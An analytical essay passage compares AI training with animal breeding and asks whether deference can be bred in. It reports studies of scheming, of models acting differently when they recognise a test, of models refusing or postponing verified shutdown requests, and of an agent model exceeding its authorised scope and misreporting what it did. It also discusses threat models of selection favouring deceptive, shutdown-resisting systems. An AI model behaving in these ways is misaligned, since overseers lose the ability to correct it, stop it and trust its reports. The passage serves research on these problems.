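A test that catches half the cheats in every generation should be more than good enough by the earlier calculation, where e is the share caught per generation. But Ofria's system tested an organism only when it carried a new mutation. Exact copies of a mutant that had passed were not tested again, yet they benefited from faster replication in every generation. In the first numerical example, a single test that removed half the feigners would set them back by only about 17 generations. Ofria's final solution worked because it removed the difference between being tested and not being tested.

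The organisms could evolve to behave differently under test because fast replication still gave them a reproductive advantage outside the test, as private disobedience does when c is greater than c′. They had no motives, and nobody had designed them to behave this way.

Goldsby and colleagues found a milder version of this in an experiment with digital organisms. They divided the organisms into 400 groups. Within a group, the organisms that did the best-rewarded task copied themselves fastest, but at regular intervals the researchers held tournaments and copied the groups that performed the widest variety of tasks. The groups came to perform an average of 4.5 of the five tasks, compared with 0.8 without tournaments. But the organisms had also evolved to time their work to the interval between tournaments, and they performed worse when the researchers moved them to a setting with a longer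 or shorter interval.

### The behavioural selection model

Training scores what an AI system does and adjusts its internal parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Today's systems have not been selected for their own reproduction, as wolves were, so the model of feigning applies to them only by analogy, with c standing for the score a system loses by deferring.

In 2025 the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model to reason about which motives such a process would produce. It starts from cognitive patterns, meaning the parts of a system's processing that drive its choices, and asks which of them would lead to actions that get those same patterns selected. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, describes three prominent answers:

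- Fitness-seekers want influence over what the system does after training, or something closely connected with it, such as reward.
- Schemers want that influence because it would help them pursue some other long-term goal, which could be almost anything.
- Kludges pursue a collection of aims that happened to score well in training, such as flattering the user.

The goat that wants offspring resembles a fitness-seeker, and the one that wants apples resembles a schemer. A system that valued deference for its own sake would probably count as a kludge, with deference among the aims that scored well. The model therefore gives deference no special status. If the scoring sometimes rewards a system for quietly ignoring an instruction, a system that always defers will score lower than a fitness-seeker, a schemer or a kludge adapted to that reward.

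Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune tried to evolve neural networks that could learn which objects were food and which were poison. The experimenters always presented food and poison alternately, so some networks did very well by reversing their last response and ignoring most of what they could sense. These networks performed like ones that had learned the difference until the experimenters randomised the order.

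All the patterns in the behavioural selection model behave alike in training if one way of behaving scores best. The follow-up post argues that the difference between them still matters in cases such as reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task. A more capable system that wanted reward for its own sake might find new ways to get it, including manipulating people. A kludge of habits that scored well in training would be unlikely to pursue such an unfamiliar strategy competently. Counting reward hacks can't show which of the two kinds of system produced them.

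The model gives little indication of how likely each pattern is, because all of them fit the same record. The follow-up also states that it leaves out reflection, which may be the most important influence on what AI systems come to want. It predicts that their motives will change after training as they communicate with one another and acquire better memories, much as culture shaped many human motives.

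Krakovna and Kramar (2023) prove a related result in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that an agent learns one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. They then show that, in a new situation where the agent can either shut down or avoid shutdown, it is likely to avoid shutdown, because many goals fit the training rewards and relatively few of them are served by stopping. The result depends on assumptions about how training picks a goal from this set. A training method that strongly favoured goals compatible with stopping could produce a different outcome.

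### Training against covert actions

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, ran an experiment that comes close to breeding against feigning. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how they trained versions of the models o3 and o4-mini to read principles against deception and reason about them before acting. They then counted covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task.

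After training, covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. Different researchers had built the tests independently of the training tasks, and the tests included more than 180 environments. The models also cited the principles in their reasoning on unfamiliar tasks. This is better evidence of a general change than good results on the training tasks would be.

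However, the training also made the models more aware that somebody might be testing them. The researchers edited the models' written reasoning and found that covert actions increased when they removed thoughts about being tested and decreased when they added them. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better recognition of tests. Ordinary training to make models more capable also increases this awareness.

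Deception fell less in conversations chosen to resemble ordinary use, from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. OpenAI measured deception differently there and warns against comparing the two reductions directly. It doesn't fully understand why the second reduction was smaller, but suggests that the models' awareness of being tested may be one factor. If so, the figures from the artificial tests overstate how much the training changed the models' behaviour in ordinary use.

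OpenAI acknowledges that training of this kind may either eliminate scheming or teach a model to conceal it better, and that both outcomes look the same from outside. Its researchers tried to tell them apart by reading the models' reasoning. A goat breeder cannot do this, and it works for developers only while a model writes its reasoning openly. If developers also penalised suspicious thoughts, they would be selecting on the written reasoning too, and a model could come to write innocent-looking reasoning just as a goat can come to leave the bucket.

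None of this shows that the models were hiding a plan. OpenAI said in the same report that it had no evidence its models in public use could suddenly begin seriously harmful scheming. The most common failures were simpler, such as a model claiming to have finished a task it had not done.

### Requests to shut down

Shutdown tests bear more directly on deference. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserts a request to stop into a recording of an AI agent at work and lets a model respond. It tested seven models with six wordings of the request at ten points in each of 150 programming tasks or sessions, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from a trusted operator.

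The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6 per cent on a second, more varied set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 per cent on recordings of real developers' sessions. The highest failure rate for any model was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. Anthropic's Fable 5 always complied on those tasks.

Compliance was lower in a version without the signature check, where Fable 5 failed to stop in 23 per cent of the tests on command-line tasks and Qwen in 47.5 per cent. Some of this may be reasonable caution, since a model that can't verify a request has to consider that somebody may have forged it. The same model can therefore look almost perfectly compliant or quite unreliable depending on a detail of the test.

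Biyani and colleagues also hid shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. A model that defers to its operator should ignore these requests, because they don't come from the operator. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 such tests. It had also stopped for 96 per cent of genuine requests on the same set of tasks without the signature check, but much of that obedience may have been a readiness to stop for any text that reads like an order. Qwen ignored all 32 hidden requests, but it also ignored nearly half the genuine ones, so this is weak evidence of good judgement.

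Inferring a motive from a refusal is equally hard. Some models kept working after the signature check confirmed that the shutdown request was genuine. On the real developers' sessions, 61 per cent of the failures came after such a confirmation. One model, Kimi K3, verified a request and then postponed the shutdown because its work was "complete and unsubmitted". Others said that the task came first or that the request looked suspicious. On one set of tasks, the models gave no explanation for about half the failures. Biyani and colleagues caution that the stated reasons do not establish the underlying motivation.

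External judges found the tests based on real developers' sessions significantly harder to recognise as tests, but the models' failure rate on them was between their rates on the two sets of benchmark tasks. Models that behaved well only when they recognised a test might be expected to comply less in the most realistic setting, so this result gives no clear sign of feigning. It doesn't rule out feigning either, because the tasks and interfaces also differed, and the models may not recognise the same tests that outside judges do.

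### Staying within authorised limits

Most decisions that an AI agent should leave to its operator don't involve a shutdown. An agent also defers when it stays within its permissions and asks before exceeding them. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model did this too unreliably. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done.

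Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* also reports that the model had become better at completing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. OpenAI had not yet investigated the cause, but training that rewarded persistence may also have made the model less likely to stop at a limit. This would resemble the problem breeders face with correlated traits, where selecting for one trait also changes another. The model would not need a hidden goal or a wish to be selected.

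The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier tested the related model GPT-6 Astra in simulated computer systems, without OpenAI's usual safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. The model can hardly have misunderstood the limit in these cases, so they are fairly direct evidence that recognising a limit does not always make it defer.

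The institute noted that the model may have behaved this way partly because it recognised that the systems were simulated. A model may be less likely to respect a limit when nothing real appears to be at stake. In the experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, awareness of a test made models behave better. If it can also make them behave worse, bad behaviour in a test, like good behaviour, is an imperfect guide to what a model would do elsewhere.

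### Whether feigning presupposes selfishness

Boudry and Friederich object to using feigned docility to explain how AI systems under human control might become selfish. They call an AI system selfish to the extent that it unconditionally wants to continue existing, and potentially to reproduce, whatever its designers want. A system that pretends to be docile to survive is already selfish in this sense, so the pretence cannot explain how it became selfish. They conclude that the argument risks being circular.

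This is a good objection to one use of the argument. The goat that wants offspring did not acquire that wish by leaving the bucket when told. Selecting goats that stop on command may have preserved the wish, but something else has to explain how it arose.

The objection is weaker against feigning in general, because feigning requires only an aim that sometimes conflicts with the creature's instructions. The goat in the orchard wants apples, and a model that kept working after a genuine request to stop may only have been trying to finish the job. Neither aim requires a desire to exist or reproduce for its own sake. If such an aim is strong enough and the creature understands how it is being judged, it has a reason to behave well when tested and differently elsewhere.

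Such aims may also predate the selection that is supposed to remove them. A language model learns from a huge body of text before developers train it with rewards. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* compares models that seek reward only within the current task, or episode, with models that seek reward after it ends. It judges the first kind more likely because training with rewards favours it. But it suggests that earlier learning might favour longer-range aims, which could survive if later training selects against them weakly or not at all. Models with these aims might also protect them by adapting their behaviour to the training. If so, the aim comes from the earlier learning and the feigning from the later training, so the explanation is not circular.

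Ofria's organisms didn't need an aim to act differently when tested. A mutation made some of them do so, and the variant spread because it replicated faster outside the test. Boudry and Friederich could reply that the organisms were not fully domesticated, because they were still competing to replicate outside the test. This limits the example but doesn't make the argument circular, since the process began with a random mutation rather than a selfish motive.

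Boudry and Friederich also require a Darwinian explanation to show gradual change. Each generation of AI systems would have to become slightly more selfish while deceiving its designers, and the designers would have to fail at every stage to select effectively against the trait. They know of no compelling reason to expect this. In the feigning model, e would have to stay below the threshold in every generation. If true deference lowers fitness by 5 per cent and feigning lowers it by 1 per cent, a designer can keep feigning from spreading by reliably catching one feigner in twenty, which supports their argument.

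But detection may decline. When a designer removes the feigners she can recognise, those she can't recognise leave more copies, and e falls among the survivors unless her tests improve. Similarly, after Ofria's first correction, organisms that had halted on familiar inputs gave way to others that got through by chance. Whether developers can stay above the threshold depends on how often they detect feigning and how much a system gains by not deferring when nobody checks. Nobody has measured either quantity for current AI systems.

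Boudry and Friederich accept that AI agents that were already selfish and understood their situation would probably subvert their own domestication. They also say their argument does not rule out catastrophic deception that arises in some other way. The origin of a motive makes little difference when deciding whether to trust an agent, just as it makes little difference to a breeder deciding whether to leave the gate open if her tests gave the goat its taste for apples or the goat already had it.

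## Whether bred docility would last in creatures cleverer than their breeders

The people who bred foxes and dogs were much cleverer than their animals. A dog can't work out what its breeder is testing for or invent anything she hasn't thought of. Nobody has bred a creature more intelligent than its breeder, so there is no direct evidence about whether docility would last in one.

The AI alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have disagreed about this since at least 2018. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

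### Christiano's argument

Yudkowsky and his colleagues often compare AI training with human evolution, which favoured reproduction and produced people who use contraception. Christiano replied in 2018 that this shows the problem exists but is little evidence of how hard it is, because nobody was trying to solve it when humans evolved. A developer who wanted an AI system to care about something would train it in situations where that aim conflicts with others it might have learned, or where nobody seems to be monitoring it. She would also try to find out what the system was thinking and use that to design harder tests.

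Christiano thought training an AI system to be corrigible was much more like breeding an animal for docility than breeding it to care about some complicated goal. He thought there was a reasonable chance that humans could already breed a race of docile superhumans using fairly basic methods.

Christiano returned to the idea in 2022, in a list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. He wrote that if humans were bred for corrigibility and friendliness, they would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the process carefully, it would plausibly break down only at a level very far beyond current human abilities. He called the conclusion tentative.

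The argument assumes that docility is a simple target for selection, that the breeder tests hard cases, and that she is never much less clever than the creatures she breeds.

Obedience is a simpler target than fitness because a breeder can see whether an animal obeys, whereas its fitness depends partly on descendants that don't exist yet. A commenter on Christiano's argument added that people with a strong trait often regard it as a virtue and try to strengthen it. Altruistic people want to be more altruistic, and some submissive people prefer a boss who tells them what to do. Humans bred for friendliness might therefore look for new ways to be friendly, although hardly anyone looks for new ways to have as many descendants as possible. But if the breeder had accidentally selected people who enjoy pleasing whoever is in charge, the same tendency could entrench the mistake, because they might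 come to admire pleasing those in charge instead of being friendly.

Christiano argued that the gap in intelligence between an overseer and the system in training could be small, because developers will have a fairly intelligent system before they have a superintelligent one, and can use each system to guide the training of the next. He also hoped to combine many copies of a system into an overseer cleverer than the system in training. He thought that even if this failed, an overseer only slightly less clever than the system would be available. In his view, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares tended to assume a huge gap without good reason.

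### Whether small steps are safer

Small steps greatly reduce the total risk only if the risk at each step falls faster than the size of the step. Suppose that going from human ability to some much higher level in one leap carries a 40 per cent chance that docility breaks down without the overseer noticing. Suppose also that a breakdown is permanent, because the faulty creature then oversees the next one. The table shows the total risk if the breeder divides the leap into equal steps.

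| Risk at each step | One leap | Ten steps | A hundred steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the gap | 40% | 34% | 33% |
| Proportional to the square of the gap | 40% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Square of the gap, plus one percentage point | 41% | 13% | 64% |

In the last row, every step carries a small extra risk unrelated to the gap, such as a mistaken idea of docility that all the overseers share. Dividing the leap into ten steps then helps, but a hundred steps make things worse. Christiano's argument depends on something like the middle row being right, and nobody knows which row is closest to the truth.

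Yudkowsky doubted that a group of overseers could control something much cleverer than they were. If people trained such a system to win their approval, he expected it to manipulate them. He also argued that a group can do harm even when its members mean well, because each might carry out one small piece of a calculation without understanding it, and none would know what the result was for.

Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. But he thought misalignment arises from specific pressures in how a system is optimised, so he wanted to combine weak agents in ways that made them more capable without adding those pressures. He proposed finding simple tasks where his and Yudkowsky's intuitions differed and running experiments on them.

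### Deference alongside other goals

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that deference is a simple target for a capable mind. They argue in the online supplement to their book that almost any goal gives such a mind a reason to resist correction. A cleverer creature is also more likely to notice when obeying would keep it from getting something it wants.

Max Harms, another researcher at MIRI, described this conflict in an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. Researchers used to suggest giving an AI system a useful goal, such as curing cancer, and also making it corrigible. But the goal gives the system reasons to resist correction. Harms proposes training the system to have corrigibility as its only goal. It would have no views of its own about how the world should be, and developers would reward it for behaviour such as shutting itself down or giving up power.

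Harms agrees with most of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but he proposes selecting for docility alone, much as Christiano's breeder does. He still considers this extremely dangerous and would prefer to slow AI development. He also thinks that current training rewards models for persisting, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. If he is right, developers are like a breeder who wants a dog that never gives up a chase but always comes when called. Docility could be easy to breed on its own but hard to breed together with persistence.

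### Testing for what a creature doesn't do

In his 2018 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky gave the example of a computer program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can run the program to check that it works, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. A breeder faces the same difficulty, because she can easily see whether a creature stops on command but not whether it has some other tendency that will matter later.

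Christiano accepted that this was a problem and suggested two remedies. A smarter overseer could examine the inner workings of the system it was training, and developers could search for the situations in which the system would behave worst. He considered both hard, and said that if someone convinced him either was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed. His argument therefore depends on the breeder being able to test hard cases.

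"You Don't Get What You Train For", chapter 4 of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, tries to show that such tests could be badly wrong. People evolved a taste for sweet food because it provided energy, and then invented sweeteners that provide almost none. Harms explains that as human intelligence improved, the human environment changed greatly, too fast for natural selection to keep up. If contraception had existed in the ancestral environment, people might have evolved to find it abhorrent. Similarly, an AI system that learned to seek a thumbs-up from its users might go on seeking it after gaining enough power to get it in other ways. Like people who understand natural selection, it could understand what its designers had wanted and still not care.

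Christiano's breeder could deal with contraception by offering it to each generation and breeding only from those who refused it. But she can't offer something nobody has invented, and cleverer creatures will invent more such things. The chapter also argues that some problems would appear only after an AI system reflected on its own aims, or after AI systems began to build others.

One defender of the comparison with evolution thinks breeding leaves out the most important change, which is going from having few options to being able to reshape the world. Suppose a king wants to know whether a general would seize the throne. He could give the general one battalion at a time, but a disloyal general might wait until he had the whole army. The king could also pretend to hand over the army, but that works only if the general believes him. It would be even harder to test what someone would do as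 emperor of the galaxy, because they would have to believe they had that power.

This objection is strong against creatures that obey only while rebellion looks unlikely to succeed. It is weaker if docility tends to fade gradually as the creatures gain power, because their breeders would then have some warning.

### The tiger's coat and the pug's breathing

After *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI alignment researchers publish, asked how MIRI would answer Christiano's argument about breeding. The commenter had found no reply in the online supplement to Chapter 4. The supplement's introductory page, *Resources for Chapter 4*, lists the difference between gradient descent (the standard way of training AI) and natural selection among the questions the chapter covers, but it doesn't mention selective breeding.

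A member of MIRI's staff who isn't a technical researcher, giving a personal view, compared AI development to the evolution of tigers' colour. Tigers are bright orange, which people find conspicuous in a green forest. Their prey are bad at telling orange from green, so selection to escape their notice did nothing to prevent the colour. AI developers may likewise shape the traits they measure and leave others free to develop in dangerous directions.

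Another reader pointed out that the tiger's camouflage works. Taken at face value, the example suggests that developers would get the traits they select for, along with some oddities that don't matter. The reader expected the reply that some of the unmonitored traits would matter a great deal, and asked for an argument that they would be disastrous. As an example of an odd but fairly harmless effect, the reader mentioned that language models have led people to use "delve" more often.

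The staff member also mentioned bulldogs and pugs, which breeders could not produce in the form they wanted without breathing problems. Unlike the tiger's colour, which its prey does not notice, this fault is obvious to any owner who hears a pug struggling to breathe. People kept breeding flat-faced dogs anyway. A developer might similarly notice that a model was becoming less deferential and accept it because the model was also becoming more useful.

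Wolves and dogs vary in fairly predictable ways, so people who breed them for docility don't need to worry that a puppy will develop radically new abilities. The staff member argued that AI systems are much less constrained, and that even specialists don't understand how they work inside. Many kinds of mind could pass the same tests, and most of them would differ from the one the developers intended.

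### Whether training favours simple rules

The commenter objected that it isn't enough to count the minds that could pass a test. The AI systems in question are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Many different settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour. According to one theory, simple rules of behaviour correspond to much larger regions of possible settings than complicated ones do, so training is more likely to find the simple rules.

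Suppose one simple rule and a million complicated rules all pass the breeder's tests. If every rule were equally likely to be learned, the simple one would have about a one in a million chance. Now suppose instead that each extra bit needed to describe a rule halves its chance. The simple rule's chance is then about 0.1 per cent if the complicated rules are each ten bits longer, 51 per cent if they are 20 bits longer, and 99.9 per cent if they are 30 bits longer. So we can't infer much from the number of possible minds unless we also know how strongly training favours the simple ones.

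The commenter cited experiments suggesting that training is fairly regular. Draxler and colleagues (2018) found that networks from separate training runs are connected by continuous paths of settings that also work well. Moschella and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on different data can represent information so similarly that one can use another's representations without extra training. The book suggests that a powerful AI's preferences might differ each time its makers trained it. The experiments are evidence against training being chaotic in general, but they don't show that two models trained in the same way would respond alike to an order to shut down.

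The MIRI staff member agreed that the preference for simple rules is real and gives some hope, but didn't think it was strong enough to solve the problem. A colleague added that the simplest rule that fits the training data may look very strange to people. The commenter's own example was a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues, which traced many image classifier errors to patterns that do help identify the images but that people find counterintuitive.

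Simplicity can even favour the wrong rule. Suppose trainers consistently reward a model for looking obedient, and can't tell when it has quietly disobeyed. "Look obedient" then predicts the rewards better than "obey", and may be no more complicated. To favour real obedience, the trainers would need examples in which obeying and looking obedient require different behaviour, and in which they can tell which one the model did.

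The participants agreed more than their tone suggested. The commenter was also very worried about superintelligence, and disputed the argument rather than the conclusion. If training reliably produces whatever the data and rewards imply, the main danger is that developers will reward the wrong things, and better data would help more than it would if training were chaotic. The commenter also pointed out that developers now successfully train models on ratings from other models, which would be hard to explain if the results were as unpredictable as the book implies.

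They also disagreed about who has to prove what. The staff member thought developers should have to show that they have constrained every trait that matters, and thought they hadn't begun to do so. Christiano claims only that bred docility would plausibly last in creatures well beyond human ability. Someone could accept his claim, put the chance of failure at 30 per cent, and still agree with MIRI that nobody should run the experiment.

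### Breeding compared with gradient descent

The January 2026 LessWrong post *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that AI training resembles breeding more than natural selection, because developers choose what a model learns from and what they reward. It also argues that training has some advantages over breeding.

One advantage is precision. In gradient descent, a computer measures how wrong the network's output is on a training example, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

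new w = w − η · ∂L/∂w.

Here w is a weight, L is the error, η is a small number that sets the step size, and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as the weight increases. A breeder can only choose among whole animals and has to wait for useful mutations. Choosing one animal out of 20 conveys at most about 4.3 bits of information, roughly as much as four coin tosses. One step of gradient descent calculates a separate correction for each weight, possibly billions in all.

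But if a weight makes no difference to the error on any training example, ∂L/∂w is zero and the same formula leaves the weight as it is. A tendency that appears only outside the training situations can therefore go uncorrected, as it can in breeding. Most weights affect behaviour in many situations, so training in one situation also changes what the model does in others, for better or worse. The post mentions emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly much more widely. People don't usually change so drastically in response to recent rewards, so neither breeding nor human upbringing would have led us to expect this.

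Another advantage is that language models have richer concepts. Dogs have no innate idea of what people want from a companion, so breeders have to approximate it by adjusting the dogs' fears and appetites. A language model learns such ideas from human writing and can describe an ideal companion in detail. The post accepts that a model can understand an idea without being moved by it, but argues that training can connect the two. For instance, developers can train a model to recognise when a distressed user holds an irrational belief and to question it gently. The same models sometimes reinforce the user's delusion instead, because developers also train them to be pleasant to talk to.

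Richer concepts could make deference more reliable, since a model might learn to respect its operator's decisions in general instead of responding to a particular tone of voice. But they also make it easier for a model to detect when somebody is testing it, which it has to do to feign deference.

The post also compares training with human learning, which adjusts a brain in similar detail. Developers, like breeders, can choose what they reward, whereas parents can't choose what a child's brain finds rewarding, and children sometimes enjoy cruelty or cheating. The post suggests that developers might even produce models that behave better than people do. Developers do have this advantage, but it is limited because they can reward only what they can recognise, and they will recognise less as a model's work becomes harder to judge.

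The two sides also differ on how well people understand the starting material. The MIRI staff member considers a neural network, unlike a dog, an unknown creature. The commenter replied that a language model begins by imitating human writing, which people can read, and that later training mostly makes some of its learned behaviour more likely. Nobody could breed a dog to speak English as well as these models do. Both descriptions are accurate, since people are familiar with a model's output but not with how the model produces it. The commenter expects the output to become less familiar as models learn more from trial and error, and from text that other models generate faster than people can check it.

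### Dogs that replace their owners

The LessWrong post presents dogs as a fairly reassuring product of breeding, but it also describes how superintelligent dogs might go wrong. Dogs love people who feed, play with and pay attention to them. Much cleverer dogs might create new owners who did all this better than any human could. They might then ignore humanity, alter people by force to make them better owners, or kill humans off while building a paradise for dogs.

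These dogs might have sincerely loved their owners during breeding, but for qualities that something else could have more of. They would prefer artificial owners much as people like artificial sweeteners. A breeder couldn't have discovered this by offering them a better owner, because none existed then.

The example is a better objection to breeding for affection than to breeding for deference. A dog that deferred to its owner would stop building a replacement when told to, however much it wanted one. But deference could go wrong in a similar way, because a creature that had learned to value following orders might create masters whose orders were clear, frequent and easy to carry out. To prevent this, the breeder would have to make the creature defer to particular people, and keep deferring to them even when it could make someone more satisfying to obey. Docility is therefore a more complicated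 target than it first seems, because it has to include whom the creature obeys and what it may do to them.

The post replies that breeders would have plenty of time to correct the dogs as they became cleverer. For AI, it suggests improving a model's values and abilities together, and pausing often to check the values. This again works only if the breeders keep up and any fault in the dogs' affection shows before the dogs are clever enough to build new owners.

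### Evidence that would separate the two sides

In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about the dispute, a pessimist says he has empirical evidence for his view. His evidence is human evolution, and his opponent complains that she was expecting evidence about AI. Experiments on AI systems could test several of the disputed points.

Both sides expect training to work in familiar situations, so good behaviour by current models can't decide between them. It would be more informative to train a series of increasingly capable models to defer in the same way, then test them in situations not used in training. Christiano's view suggests that deference would hold up or decline slowly as ability rose. If a model deferred almost perfectly until it gained some new ability, and then often failed to defer, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

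Researchers could also train the same model several times, changing only the random numbers used at the start, and compare what the trained models do in unfamiliar situations. If the models made the same mistakes, that would count against the book's suggestion of chaos, and developers could predict and correct those mistakes. If each model made different mistakes, checking one would reveal little about the others.

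The risk of a growing gap can also be measured. One team could plant hidden faults in models of different abilities, and another could use weaker models to look for them. If the share of missed faults fell much faster than the gap in ability, small steps would be worth taking. If some faults escaped every weaker model, however small the gap, more steps would only add to the risk.

Harms's proposal also suggests comparing models trained only to defer with models trained to defer while pursuing other goals. According to Wilbin, almost nobody had done empirical work on the idea by the time of the interview. The shutdown tests published since then measure how often existing models stop, but developers also trained those models to do many other things.

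If one of these experiments gave a model a real opportunity to take control and the model took it, the experimenters couldn't undo the result. Even a thousand trials without a failure would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3 per cent, and only in situations like those tested. Christiano would need another reason to think a model's deference doesn't depend on how much power it has, perhaps from examining how the model makes decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares would need to say which results short of a catastrophe would change their minds.

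## Whether AI development resembles natural selection or breeding

Christiano and Yudkowsky argue about a single breeder who controls every creature she breeds, but AI development has many breeders. Companies and governments build competing systems, customers choose among them, and developers copy one another's successes. Even if each developer could breed a docile system, the systems that spread might be the ones that defer least, depending on which systems people copy and why.

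### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. They vary, partly because a bank and an army want different things from an agent. Later systems resemble earlier ones because developers modify existing models, reuse data and designs that worked, and imitate their rivals, and people copy some systems more than others.

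A system doesn't have to reproduce itself for this to happen. Hendrycks gives web browsers as one example. Microsoft required people to use Internet Explorer for certain websites and prevented them from removing it, but it became slow and unreliable, and users abandoned it. Its successor, Microsoft Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Chrome's design spread to a rival's product without any browser copying itself.

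Hendrycks then imagines how this process could go wrong. Companies give their agents open-ended goals, along with limits such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. That agent can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and can also break the law when doing so would help and nobody would notice. The agent does slightly better, so other companies copy it or lose business. After months without visible mistakes, companies check their agents less and let them control bank accounts or hire and fire staff.

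Some traits could help a system spread without improving its work. A company is more likely to drop a system it can easily switch off than one its daily operations depend on. A system that only seems useful may spread as well as a useful one if buyers can't tell them apart.

Hendrycks regards natural selection among AI systems as certain once the conditions hold, with only its strength uncertain. It would be strong if there were many different systems, they changed quickly, and companies or countries competed fiercely. He imagines AI systems that eventually modify their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour.

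Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. This definition is broad enough to cover a system that automates a task and leaves people without jobs, even if the system did exactly what the employer asked and would stop if told to. Some of his predictions could therefore come true even if AI systems were perfectly deferential. Only his narrower predictions concern deference. He predicts that the systems that spread will deceive their overseers, ignore limits and resist being switched off.

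### Why cooperation might not extend to people

Natural selection has also produced much cooperation, so Hendrycks asks whether the mechanisms behind it would restrain AI systems. He thinks reciprocity would work only while people had something to offer. People often cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, which can do little for them in return. Systems far more capable than people might still gain from helping one another, but would gain little from helping people. However, people control the electricity and computers that AI systems run on, so people would have plenty to offer until they lost that control.

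Kin selection would favour other AI systems over people. Hendrycks points out that we are more closely related to cows than to AIs, although Hamilton's rule doesn't measure relatedness by overall resemblance. He also reverses the rule by requiring the ratio of cost to benefit to exceed relatedness. His conclusion still holds after both corrections, because a person doesn't carry an AI system's variant for helping people, so the relatedness between them is zero.

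Selection between groups would protect people only if a group that included them did better than a group of AI systems alone. It can also make groups more hostile to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, help members of their own troop and attack other troops.

Hendrycks identifies three assumptions behind the hope that more intelligent AI systems would also be more moral: that reason can discover moral truths, that people would benefit if the systems applied them, and that the systems would choose to do so. If each assumption had an independent 70 per cent chance of being true, all three would have about a 34 per cent chance of being true together. A system that aimed to maximise total pleasure might decide to replace people with digital minds that needed less space and energy. One that followed Kant might refuse to kill or deceive people but not care whether they flourished.

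Even if all three assumptions were true, they would not produce deference. A system that acted on its own moral judgement might treat people very well and still refuse to stop when they asked, if it thought they were wrong.

### Degrees of natural selection

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but reply that these are only a minimum. They use a framework from Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" of several dimensions according to how closely they resemble the clearest cases of natural selection.

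Natural selection requires copying that is accurate enough to preserve useful variants, but not so perfect that no new ones arise. Animal and plant cells generally make no more than about one lasting error for every ten billion DNA letters they copy. Computers can copy a model exactly, so new variants may come mostly from designers. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks leaves this unclear.

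The fitness landscape can also be smooth or rugged, depending on how gradually success changes as a trait changes. On a smooth landscape, a slightly better eye helps slightly, so selection can improve eyes step by step. On a rugged one, most small changes are disastrous. Engineers can get past a rugged stretch by redesigning a system from scratch, which natural selection can't do.

In the clearest cases of natural selection, success also depends more on an individual's own features than on luck or circumstances. Internet Explorer owed much of its early success to Microsoft's monopoly, so we can infer little about the browser itself from that success.

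AI systems arguably also have something like the reproductive specialisation of animals, in which only eggs and sperm pass on genes. A skin cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, however well it does. Similarly, a copy of a model that serves customers doesn't turn into the next model, which the developer builds from versions and data it has kept. If one copy finds a clever way to disobey, later models will inherit it only if the developer passes it on, for instance by training them on records of that copy's work.

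Traits can pass from parents to offspring or between unrelated individuals, as when bacteria exchange genes. AI developers constantly borrow from one another, and Boudry and Friederich think natural selection weakens as this mixes the lines of descent. But borrowing can also make a trait spread faster. If one company finds that customers pay more for agents that ask fewer questions, its rivals can copy the feature without waiting for it to evolve in their own products.

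Boudry and Friederich consider the most important dimension to be how much intelligent agents direct the process. People can direct both how new variants arise and which ones are selected, and the selection matters more. A breeder can rely on random mutations and still get obedient dogs if she chooses which dogs breed.

### Two senses of natural selection

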